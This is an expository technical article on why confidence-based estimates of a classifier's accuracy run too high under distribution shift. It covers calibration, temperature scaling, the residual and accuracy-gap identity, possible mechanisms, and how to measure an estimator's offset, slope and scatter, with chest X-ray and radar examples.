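# Why Confidence-Based Accuracy Estimates Run Too High Under Distribution Shift, and How Far Residual Correction Helps

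## Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy on a dataset is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, the correct class for each input, which a person usually has to supply. Unsupervised accuracy estimation means estimating accuracy without labels. Many of the methods start from the probabilities that the classifier already outputs with its predictions.

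Suppose a hospital wants to use a chest X-ray classifier developed elsewhere. It has thousands of its own X-rays, but labelling them takes specialists' time. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives that expense as the reason an accuracy estimate for new hospitals, patients and scanners would be so valuable, and Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) use the same example to introduce the problem in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. The hospital does have the accuracy that the developers measured on their own patients, but that figure may not hold for the hospital's patients.

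Researchers have doubted that it does for some time. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, were already testing pneumonia detectors across three institutions, with 158,323 radiographs. More recently Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. The AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, fell by between 7.3 and 12.5 points. (The Stanford test set had only 202 images, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

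The change is also hard to predict. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At two hospitals in Hanoi the average AUC went up, probably because the labels there were cleaner. At Stanford it went down slightly, but the share of edema cases that one network caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. That network still ranked the edema patients well, but the cut-off that suited the NIH data was wrong for Stanford.

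The problem extends beyond hospitals. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, point out that in many deployed systems the labels arrive after a long delay or never. Operators have mostly monitored the inputs instead, hoping that a change in them signals a change in performance. Often it doesn't, and they pay for unnecessary retraining.

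### Average confidence

The source is the distribution the training data came from, and its examples are labeled. The target is the new distribution, for which only unlabeled inputs are available.

For each input, a neural network classifier outputs one real number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z₁, …, z_c are the logits for c classes, the probability of class j is

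p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c)).

If the logits for three classes are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence is the largest probability, about 0.79.

Average confidence (AC) is the mean confidence over a dataset. Suppose the hospital runs five X-rays through the classifier and gets confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.56. Their mean is 0.78, so the classifier is estimated to get 78% of such X-rays right. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) still start from this calculation in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, but they warn that the estimate tends to be too high with raw softmax outputs.

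Doctors sometimes need a measure other than accuracy, even when the accuracy estimate is good. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one network, when moved from one X-ray collection to another, had a specificity of 0.999 and a sensitivity of 0.001, so it cleared nearly every healthy patient but missed nearly every sick one. If 5% of patients were sick, a model like this would be about 95% accurate. Li and colleagues extend confidence-based estimates to sensitivity, precision and other measures for this reason.

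### Calibration, and what it buys

Nothing in the softmax formula makes 0.79 the probability of being right. The property that would is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with an example: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

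If the classifier is calibrated, AC equals accuracy in expectation. Accuracy is the probability of a correct prediction, which is the average of P(correct | confidence = p) over the distribution of confidences. Under calibration, each of those terms is p, so the average is the expected confidence.

All the probabilities in this argument refer to a single distribution, so the model has to be calibrated on the target for the argument to give the target accuracy. Calibration on the source isn't enough, because the X-rays that receive a confidence of 0.8 at the new hospital may be harder than the ones that received 0.8 at the old one.

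A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfectly calibrated model that outputs 0.60 has a 40% chance of being wrong. Calibration is also a stronger condition than AC needs to match the accuracy. If a model gives half of the inputs a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 80% of them, and gives the other half 0.6 and is right on 70%, neither group is calibrated, but AC and accuracy are both 0.75 because the two errors cancel.

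Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of miscalibration, doesn't allow this cancelling. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. In the example above, ECE is 0.10. By the triangle inequality, the error of AC can't exceed the ECE computed on the same data, but it can be much smaller, so a high ECE doesn't by itself mean that the accuracy estimate is poor.

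Kivimäki and colleagues formalized the argument. If the model is calibrated on the target and the inputs are independent draws from it, AC is an unbiased estimator of the target accuracy (its average over repeated samples equals the true value) and a consistent one (it converges on the true value as the sample grows). Consistency follows from a bound on the variance. A confidence lies between 0 and 1, so if its mean is μ, its variance is at most μ(1 − μ), and so at most 1/4. Averaging n independent confidences divides the variance by n, so AC's variance is at most 1/(4n). Its standard deviation is therefore at most 0.05 with 100 inputs and 0.005 with 10,000.

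They also calculate how far one batch's accuracy should stray from its AC. Under calibration, each prediction is like the toss of a biased coin whose chance of success is the confidence, and the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For the five X-rays, the expected number of correct predictions is 3.90 and the standard deviation is 0.87. If a radiologist then found that only three were correct, accuracy would be 60% against an estimate of 78%. That gap is about one standard deviation, so it would not be evidence of miscalibration.

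Their simulation behaves as the theory predicts. They drew the confidences first, then randomly marked each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, so calibration held by construction. As they gradually mixed in harder data, lowering the accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%, AC continued to match the true accuracy on average, in batches of 100 and of 500. This checks the mathematics, but not whether real networks are calibrated on real target data. Calibration matters even with large samples, because more data reduces the variance of the estimate but doesn't remove bias from miscalibration. If a model is overconfident by ten points at the new hospital, an estimate from a million X-rays will be very precise but still ten points too high.

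Accuracy estimation probably can't easily avoid the calibration problem, either. Moreo proves for two-class problems that a perfect calibrator for unlabelled target data would yield a perfect accuracy estimator, and vice versa. A method that estimated accuracy correctly for every classifier and every dataset would therefore also solve calibration under shift.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are poorly calibrated even on data from the source, with an ECE that is typically between 4% and 10%. Their preferred remedy is temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

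confidence = largest entry of softmax(z / T).

A temperature above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. With the logits from before, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.79 to 0.59, and T = 0.75 raises it to 0.87. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. To choose T, one minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled source data not used in training. This loss grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Li and colleagues describe a variant that picks the T at which AC matches the known accuracy on those data.

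Temperature scaling works well for a method with a single parameter, T. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. But Guo and colleagues assume that the data for fitting T and the data for testing it come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails when a classifier is moved to a different hospital.

Zhang and colleagues tested temperature scaling across hospitals. Their networks were underconfident on the Stanford images, so the fitted temperatures were all below 1 (0.75 to 0.82) and scaling raised the confidences. On MIMIC-CXR, the average confidence of wrong predictions then rose in all four combinations of network and disease, for instance from 0.721 to 0.764. Some of that rise is automatic, since a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The more telling result is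 that the correction fitted on the Stanford images barely changed ECE on MIMIC-CXR in any of the four combinations.

### How source and target can differ

Two idealised kinds of change come up constantly in this literature. Write X for the input and Y for its correct class.

- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of X changes, but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. The new hospital sees older patients or uses a different scanner, and any given image would still get the same diagnosis.
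- **Label shift:** the class frequencies change, but the distribution of X within each class stays the same. In Moreo's example a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia far more common, while an infected lung looks the way it always did.

Label shift alone can change accuracy substantially. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 91.5%. If 40% are sick and the error rates in each class stay the same, its accuracy is 81%.

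Another type is concept shift, where the correct class for a given input changes, as when two hospitals apply different criteria to the same image. Real shifts often combine several types. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, software extracted the American training labels from written reports, while five radiologists agreed on the labels in Hanoi, and the patients also differed. Kivimäki and colleagues stress that any estimator must assume something about the kind of shift, and unlabelled inputs alone can't confirm the assumption.

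### The residual and the accuracy gap

The residual of a model on a dataset D is its average confidence minus its true accuracy:

r(D) = AC(D) − Acc(D).

A positive residual means the model is overconfident, so AC overstates its accuracy. The accuracy gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, so it is positive when the model does worse on the target data.

Suppose the classifier has an AC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.90 at the hospital that developed it, and an AC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75 at the new one. The source residual is +0.02, the target residual is +0.10 and the accuracy gap is 0.15. Replacing each accuracy by AC minus the residual gives an identity that always holds:

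accuracy gap = (source AC − target AC) + target residual − source residual.

Here that is 0.07 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.15. The developers can compute the bracketed term, the difference in confidence, without target labels, and they can measure the source residual on their labelled data. Only the target residual is unknown.

### Neighbouring problems

Estimating a classifier's accuracy over a dataset is a different task from finding the individual inputs it gets wrong. Chapagai and colleagues wanted to find individual errors. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false, and keeping only the half with scores furthest above the cut-off reduced this to 42.1%. This kind of filtering only requires wrong findings to score lower than right ones. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence would leave the ranking unchanged but lower AC by 20 points. Conversely, if a classifier gave every input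 a confidence of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, its AC would equal its accuracy, but its confidences would not help identify any mistakes.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs from classes that were absent in training, so that the model can decline to answer (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*). Accuracy estimation differs because the source and target normally have the same classes, and every input counts toward the estimate.

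A third line of research predicts the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy on one distribution. Many papers call this difference the generalisation gap, but many also use that name for the accuracy gap. Guillory and colleagues note that such methods use only the model and its training data, so for a given model they would predict the same accuracy on every target.

### The test sets

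Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the source. The targets that recur are these:

- **ImageNet-V2:** new photographs, gathered by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible.
- **ImageNet-Sketch:** sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-Rendition:** paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 of the classes.
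- **ImageNet-A:** unaltered photographs that its makers picked because they defeat ImageNet classifiers.
- **ImageNet-C:** the ImageNet validation images under 19 types of artificial corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity.
- **BREEDS:** ImageNet classes merged into broader ones, with different subclasses in source and target, so that a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and face others in the test.
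- **WILDS:** a collection of tasks with shifts from real applications, including tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and identifying animals in photographs from new camera traps (iWildCam).

When a target dataset covers only some of the classes, Guillory and colleagues compare it with source images from those classes alone. Across their models, the gap between source and target accuracy averaged 0.23 on natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, 0.33 on artificial corruptions and 0.87 on ImageNet-A. These gaps are the average errors from assuming that source accuracy carries over to the target.

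## Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

A developer who has calibrated a classifier on source data may expect its average confidence to match its accuracy on the target. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Among source inputs that get confidence p, the classifier is right on a share p.
2. The same holds among target inputs that get confidence p.
3. Therefore AC on the target equals accuracy on the target.

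The developer can check the first statement on labelled source data. The second is false, because calibration concerns average accuracy over all the inputs that share a confidence, and a shift can change which inputs those are. The third follows from the second.

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every X-ray in two groups, but is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. At the developers' hospital the groups are mixed 75:25, so accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the classifier is calibrated. At the new hospital the mix is 25:75, so accuracy is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. AC is 0.8 at both hospitals, so the residual is zero at the source and 0.2 at the target, and the 20-point drop in accuracy can't be detected from the confidences.

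Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, found something similar in real data. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort messages from ten internet discussion groups. Then they tested it on messages from ten other groups, and on the original messages with some words swapped for random ones. At the same average confidence of 0.873, accuracy was 58.5% on the scrambled messages and 7.4% on the new groups. (The second figure is partly an artefact. Each new group took the label of its neighbour in the list, so the "correct" answers were somewhat arbitrary.)

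A stricter condition is that the confidence for each input x equals the probability that the prediction for x is correct. AC would then still equal accuracy under covariate shift, because accuracy on any dataset is the average of those probabilities over its inputs. In the example, the two groups would get confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and AC at the new hospital would be 0.6, equal to the accuracy there.

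This is hard to satisfy because the confidences would have to be right even for inputs unlike anything in the source, which can't be checked with source data. They would also stop being right if the same inputs were labeled differently. Suppose 90% of radiologists at the first hospital would call a certain image pneumonia, but only 60% would at the second, where the criteria are stricter. A confidence of 0.9 for that image is then correct at the first hospital and 30 percentage points too high at the second.

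None of this explains why AC is usually too high. If the new hospital had only X-rays from the first group, accuracy would be 0.9 and AC would be ten points too low.

### Confidence falls, but less than accuracy

Confidence usually falls on unfamiliar data, but by less than accuracy does. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes and tested them on the remaining subtypes. For example, a classifier might learn "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes and then be tested on ships. Across four image collections and up to five architectures, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points, while average confidence fell by only 2 to 16.

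One of their networks, a ResNet-50 with 25 broad ImageNet categories, went from 91.0% accuracy to 60.7%, while its average confidence went from 93.4% to 82.3%. The source residual is 2.4 points and the target residual 21.6, so the identity from the previous section reads

30.3 = 11.1 + 21.6 − 2.4.

The fall in confidence covers just over a third of the fall in accuracy.

How far confidence lags behind accuracy depends on the kind of shift. Su and colleagues corrupted images of familiar subtypes with effects such as blur and noise until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes, an average of about 28 points over four tasks. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images but only 9.9 on clean images of new subtypes, and both falls were well short of the loss in accuracy. The researchers tested only one architecture, and on one of the tasks just three types of corruption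 were mild enough to use.

Several mechanisms may help keep confidence high when accuracy falls, and the kind of evidence for them varies. Two are simple arithmetic, since confidence has a lower limit and picking test inputs because the model gets them wrong lowers the measured accuracy. Proofs of overconfidence exist for logistic regression and for networks very far from their training data, but only under narrow conditions. Researchers have measured logits growing during training and temperatures fitted to source data failing on shifted data. Misleading features, or errors amplified by the softmax, could plausibly cause the overestimates seen in practice, but this is still a conjecture.

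### Training that rewards extreme probabilities

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) splits an input's logit vector into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a length. Once the network classifies a training example correctly, increasing the length lowers the loss without changing the prediction.

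If the first class is correct, the logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 from the previous section give a loss of 0.24. Doubling them raises the confidence from 0.79 to 0.95 and reduces the loss to 0.05. Doubling would increase the loss on a misclassified example, but a network that fits nearly all of its training data has few such examples to offset the gain from larger logits.

Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the logit vectors kept getting longer during training. The vectors also got longer for pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. When the researchers held the length constant during training, the network's confidence on one image from outside those classes dropped from 1.0 to 0.14. This is good evidence that the length affects confidence, but it doesn't measure a residual, because these images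 have no correct class.

Overconfidence also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and there are many more examples (n) than input variables (d). At every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, the fitted model is too confident by roughly a constant times d/n. This happens because the fitted weights differ from the true ones. If the weight vector is too long or points in a slightly wrong direction, the model's probabilities are more extreme than the true ones. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and no penalty on large weights, and such a penalty would generally reduce the effect. Without a penalty, if a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly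 in the training data, the weights grow without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

But all of this also happens on source data, where temperature scaling can largely correct it. It helps explain why raw confidences are generally too high, while the bias that remains on the target after calibration on the source needs another explanation.

### Logits far from the training data

One possible reason confidence stays high is that logits keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in ReLU networks, a common type whose units output the larger of their input and zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

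As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the softmax turns them into a confidence that approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region. A temperature of 3 doesn't prevent it, because an input about three times as far out gets the same confidence that the original got without the temperature. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to the network rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

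The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values can't, as Hein and colleagues point out. For realistic inputs, the usual tendency may be the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets of images and text and found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the class frequencies in the training data, so confidence is low when there are many equally common classes. In the networks they examined layer by layer, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominated the output.

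Kang and colleagues mention exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. Qadeer and colleagues found another exception when their classifier for handwritten digits approached 100% confidence on random noise and on images filled with a single shade.

Kang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition and the two BREEDS tasks that Su and colleagues also used. Their result is compatible with the lag in confidence, since confidence can fall with distance and still fall too little. Together, the two findings make runaway logits an unlikely main cause of high AC on ordinary image benchmarks.

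### Features that stop predicting the label

A classifier can also rely on a feature that is correlated with the label only in the source data. Suppose the developers' hospital uses a portable scanner mainly for very ill patients, and 90% of its portable scans show pneumonia. A classifier might learn to predict pneumonia with a confidence of 0.9 whenever an image looks like a portable scan. Now suppose the new hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, and half of its patients have pneumonia. The scans look the same, so the confidence stays at 0.9, but accuracy is 50%.

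This would fit the results on new subtypes. The images are sharp and look normal, so they may contain many of the features that produced confident predictions in training, even where those features now point to the wrong category. Su and colleagues mention a related idea from earlier work, that training inflates the logits of groups with few examples. A subtype with no examples would be the extreme case. Su and colleagues didn't identify which features their networks used, so the explanation is still a guess.

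They did find a problem beyond general overconfidence. The chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one (an AUC, as in the previous section) fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the four collections. Rescaling confidences can't fix that, because it leaves their order unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar decline for models that analyse satellite images. On clean data, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. This benefit shrank to nothing as the shift became more severe, and for the most overconfident models, discarding those predictions lowered accuracy.

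### One temperature, fitted on easy data

The previous section described a temperature fitted on Stanford X-rays that barely changed calibration error at another hospital. Failures like that are common. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports that temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 gave a calibration error of 0.003 on ordinary test images, where accuracy was 96%, and 0.107 on shifted ones, where accuracy was 70%. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compares several calibration methods on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Every method's error rises as the corruption gets more severe, and temperature scaling does especially badly under heavy noise. Su and colleagues also tried recalibrating on familiar subtypes, which narrowed the calibration gap between familiar and new subtypes but didn't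 close it.

A simple case shows why a temperature may not transfer from source to target data. Suppose a network has two classes and the larger logit always exceeds the smaller by 4. After scaling, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−4/T)) for every input. If the network is right on 90% of the source data, the best T is about 1.8, which makes the confidence 0.9. If it is right on only 70% of the target data, the best T for that data is about 4.7, which makes the confidence 0.7. With the source temperature, AC on the target data stays at 0.9, although accuracy is 0.7.

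Zou, Deng and Zheng make this argument more generally in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*. Wrong predictions contribute much more to the loss than right ones, so the temperature that minimises the loss depends on the ratio of wrong to right predictions in the calibration data. They tested this with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where the ratio was 0.27, or about 79% accuracy. They built calibration sets with other ratios by choosing among the same images, fitted a temperature on each set, and applied it to ordinary ImageNet test data. Calibration was generally good when the set's ratio was close to 0.27 and poor when it was far from it.

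The experiment shows that difficulty matters, but it used no shifted test data, and Zou and colleagues call their extension of the argument to shifted data tentative. Difficulty also can't be the only cause. Su and colleagues found that corrupted images and new subtypes left ResNet-50 with different average confidences at the same accuracy, so a temperature that made AC match accuracy on one would be wrong for the other.

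### Test sets chosen for their errors, and the floor on confidence

Some test sets are hard because their makers selected inputs that models get wrong. If a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every input in a pool and gets 80% of them right, then keeping all the mistakes and one in ten of the correct predictions lowers accuracy to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or 29%. Average confidence (AC) stays at 0.8 because the inputs themselves are unaltered. Even confidence that was correct for every input in the original pool would overestimate accuracy here, because choosing inputs by whether the label matches the prediction changes the distribution of labels given inputs.

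ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, so part of its huge accuracy gap must come from that selection. A large bias on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence about what will happen at a new hospital, where patients aren't selected that way.

The largest of K probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/K, so AC can't fall below 1/K even when accuracy is zero. With two classes, AC is at least 50%, so a model with 30% accuracy has a residual of at least 20 points, however uncertain its outputs are.

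The floor hardly matters when there are more classes. BERT's accuracy on the new discussion groups was 7.4%, below the 10% floor for ten labels, but the floor accounts for fewer than three of the 80 points in BERT's residual. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the floor is 0.1%.

### How the softmax amplifies errors

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, look for the problem in the softmax itself. (MaNo is the name of the accuracy estimator that they built on this analysis.) They write each logit as a true logit plus an error ε_k, where the softmax of the true logits would give the true class probabilities p_k. Let s be the probabilities that the network actually outputs. They prove that

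0 ≤ KL(p‖s) ≤ Σ_k p_k (max_l ε_l − ε_k),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If every logit has the same error the bound is zero, and rightly so, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax. The bound is large when the errors differ a lot between classes and the classes that are truly likely have the lower ones.

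The softmax exponentiates the logits, which magnifies any errors in them. An error of 1 in a logit multiplies its exponential by 2.7, and an error of 3 multiplies it by 20. Xie and colleagues therefore tried replacing exp(z) with the first three terms of its series, 1 + z + z²/2, which grows much more slowly. They compared the two versions on Office-Home and PACS, two collections of images in several visual styles. The score computed with the softmax predicted accuracy better on Office-Home, where their network was well calibrated. On PACS, where it was poorly calibrated, only the truncated version worked.

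That is some evidence that the exponential makes accuracy estimates worse when the logits are unreliable. But we can infer little from it, or from the bound, about the direction of the bias. In the three-class example, an error of +1 in the largest logit raises the confidence from 0.79 to 0.91, and an error of −1 lowers it to 0.57.

Errors in a classifier's logits can bias its confidence upward because it predicts the class with the largest logit, errors included. On hard inputs, this tends to be a class whose error is positive. Suppose there are two classes, and the error moves the difference between their logits up or down by 1 with equal probability.

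- **Hard input:** the true difference is 0, so each class has a probability of 0.5. Either error gives a confidence of 0.73, with an accuracy of 0.5.
- **Easy input:** the true difference is 2, so the likelier class has a probability of 0.88. The classifier always picks it, with a confidence of 0.95 or 0.73. The average is 0.84, slightly below the accuracy.

The same errors make the classifier overconfident by 23 points on hard inputs and underconfident by 4 on easy ones. If shifted data contain more hard inputs or cause larger logit errors, AC will tend to be too high. This example is invented, and nobody can check it directly in a real network because the true logits can't be observed.

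### Shifts in the predicted labels

Another argument starts from the classes that a model predicts. Lu, Qin and colleagues proposed it in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023). *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to radars that detect ships and buoys at sea.

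Both groups show that the error rate implied by AC, 1 − AC, equals a Wasserstein distance between the model's output probabilities and its own predicted labels. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single output with confidence c, the distance to the predicted label is 1 − c, and every other label is at least as far away. AC therefore compares the outputs with the set of labels that gives the lowest possible error estimate. Zang and colleagues conclude that AC underestimates the error rate.

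The conclusion doesn't follow in general. A model that gives every input a confidence of 0.7 and is always right has an implied error rate of 30% and a true one of zero, even though its own predictions are the nearest labels. A narrower result does follow from the two groups. If 10 of 100 radar echoes contain a target and the detector reports targets in 40, at least 30 of its answers must be wrong. This minimum error rate, 0.3, is the shift in predicted labels. If AC is 0.9, the implied error rate is only 0.1, so AC must be too high by at least 20 percentage points.

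Zang and colleagues tested this on recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, made in 71 hourly sessions under different sea conditions. They trained eight detectors, each on one session, and tested each on the other 70. AC was often far too optimistic, above all when the true error rate was high. It was off by 32 points when the detector only had to tell targets from clutter and by 38 points with five classes, averaged over bands of true error rate so that the many easy sessions didn't dominate. AC's error also grew with the shift in predicted labels, as Lu and colleagues had found on corrupted CIFAR images.

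The correlation is less informative than it looks. The true error rate can't be lower than the shift in predicted labels, so a large shift only occurs when the model makes many mistakes, which is also when AC can overestimate accuracy the most. Computing the shift also requires the true class frequencies, which the operator of a deployed radar doesn't know. But the analysis identifies a dangerous kind of failure, in which the detector starts confidently labeling most clutter as targets.

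### When the sign reverses

If confidence changes too little when accuracy changes, it should be too high on hard data and too low on easy data. Models are sometimes underconfident. The chest X-ray networks in the previous section that needed temperatures below 1 were underconfident on Stanford images, and Bai and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can be underconfident at some confidence levels if the data follow certain curves other than the logistic one. Neither result tests the prediction, because a test needs a task whose difficulty can vary while everything else stays the same.

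In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on a task they designed, called LifeEval. They registered their analysis plan in advance. Each model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

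On the hardest version, within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The residual, which is confidence minus actual probability, fell from +24.6 points to −11.5. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it as regression to the mean: confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when a task gets harder or easier.

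The other question sets roughly fit the pattern. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and most were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where they did well. These sets differ in more than difficulty, so they are weaker evidence. Across all the sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%.

A stated percentage differs from a softmax probability, and LifeEval varies the difficulty of questions instead of moving a model to new data. For three of the models, Michael and colleagues also examined the probabilities of the answer tokens, which are closer to a classifier's confidence. These tended to be even higher than the stated percentages, although the reasoning the models wrote before answering had probably inflated them. For classifiers, the study makes regression to the mean a credible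 explanation of why confidence-based estimates usually run too high. It also suggests that AC would tend to be too low on a target easier than the source.

The effect was much stronger in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. Models trained to reason at length averaged 0.17, and the others averaged 0.73.

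Training models to estimate their confidence accurately can also reduce the problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, found that a small language model with 13.8% accuracy on mathematics problems had a calibration error of 0.77. They then trained models on mathematics to state their chance of success before answering, rewarding accurate estimates. One model's calibration error on factual questions, which were not part of the training, fell from 0.66 to 0.14.

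## How to detect and measure the bias of an accuracy estimate

Checking whether average confidence (AC) is too high on a target dataset requires the true accuracy, and therefore labels. Researchers therefore study estimators on shifted datasets that have labels. They compute each estimate from the inputs alone, compute the true accuracy using the labels, and compare the two. Repeating this on several shifts can show whether the errors follow a pattern, which a single shift cannot show because almost any estimate will be off by some amount.

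Bias is usually shown in a scatter plot with true accuracy on the horizontal axis and estimated accuracy on the vertical axis. Each point is one shifted dataset, or one pairing of a model with a dataset. A perfect estimator's points would all lie on the identity line, y = x, and points above the line are overestimates. A point's signed vertical distance from the line is the estimate minus the true accuracy, which for AC is the residual.

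Suppose five hospitals with labelled X-rays try out the same classifier, with these invented results:

| Hospital | True accuracy | Estimate | Error (estimate − truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | +0.13 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

Four of the five points lie above the identity line. All five together also rise less steeply than the line, because from hospital 1 to hospital 5 the true accuracy increases by 40 percentage points and the estimate by only 18.

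### Offset, slope and scatter

An estimator's points can miss the identity line because they are too high or too low on average (offset), rise too slowly or too fast (slope), or don't lie on a straight line (scatter).

The offset is the mean error. Here the mean estimate is 0.80 and the mean accuracy is 0.70, so the offset is +0.10.

The slope b comes from a least-squares line that predicts the estimate from the true accuracy. It equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the true accuracy. The true accuracies differ from their mean by −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0.20, and the estimates differ from theirs by −0.09, −0.07, 0, 0.07 and 0.09. The products of these pairs add up to 0.05 and the squares of the true deviations add up to 0.10, so b = 0.5, which means the estimate drops by about five points when true accuracy drops by ten.

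The fitted line passes through 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The estimates differ from it by +0.01, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and −0.01, and these differences are the scatter.

The mean squared error splits exactly into these parts:

mean squared error = offset² + (1 − b)² × variance of the truth + mean squared scatter.

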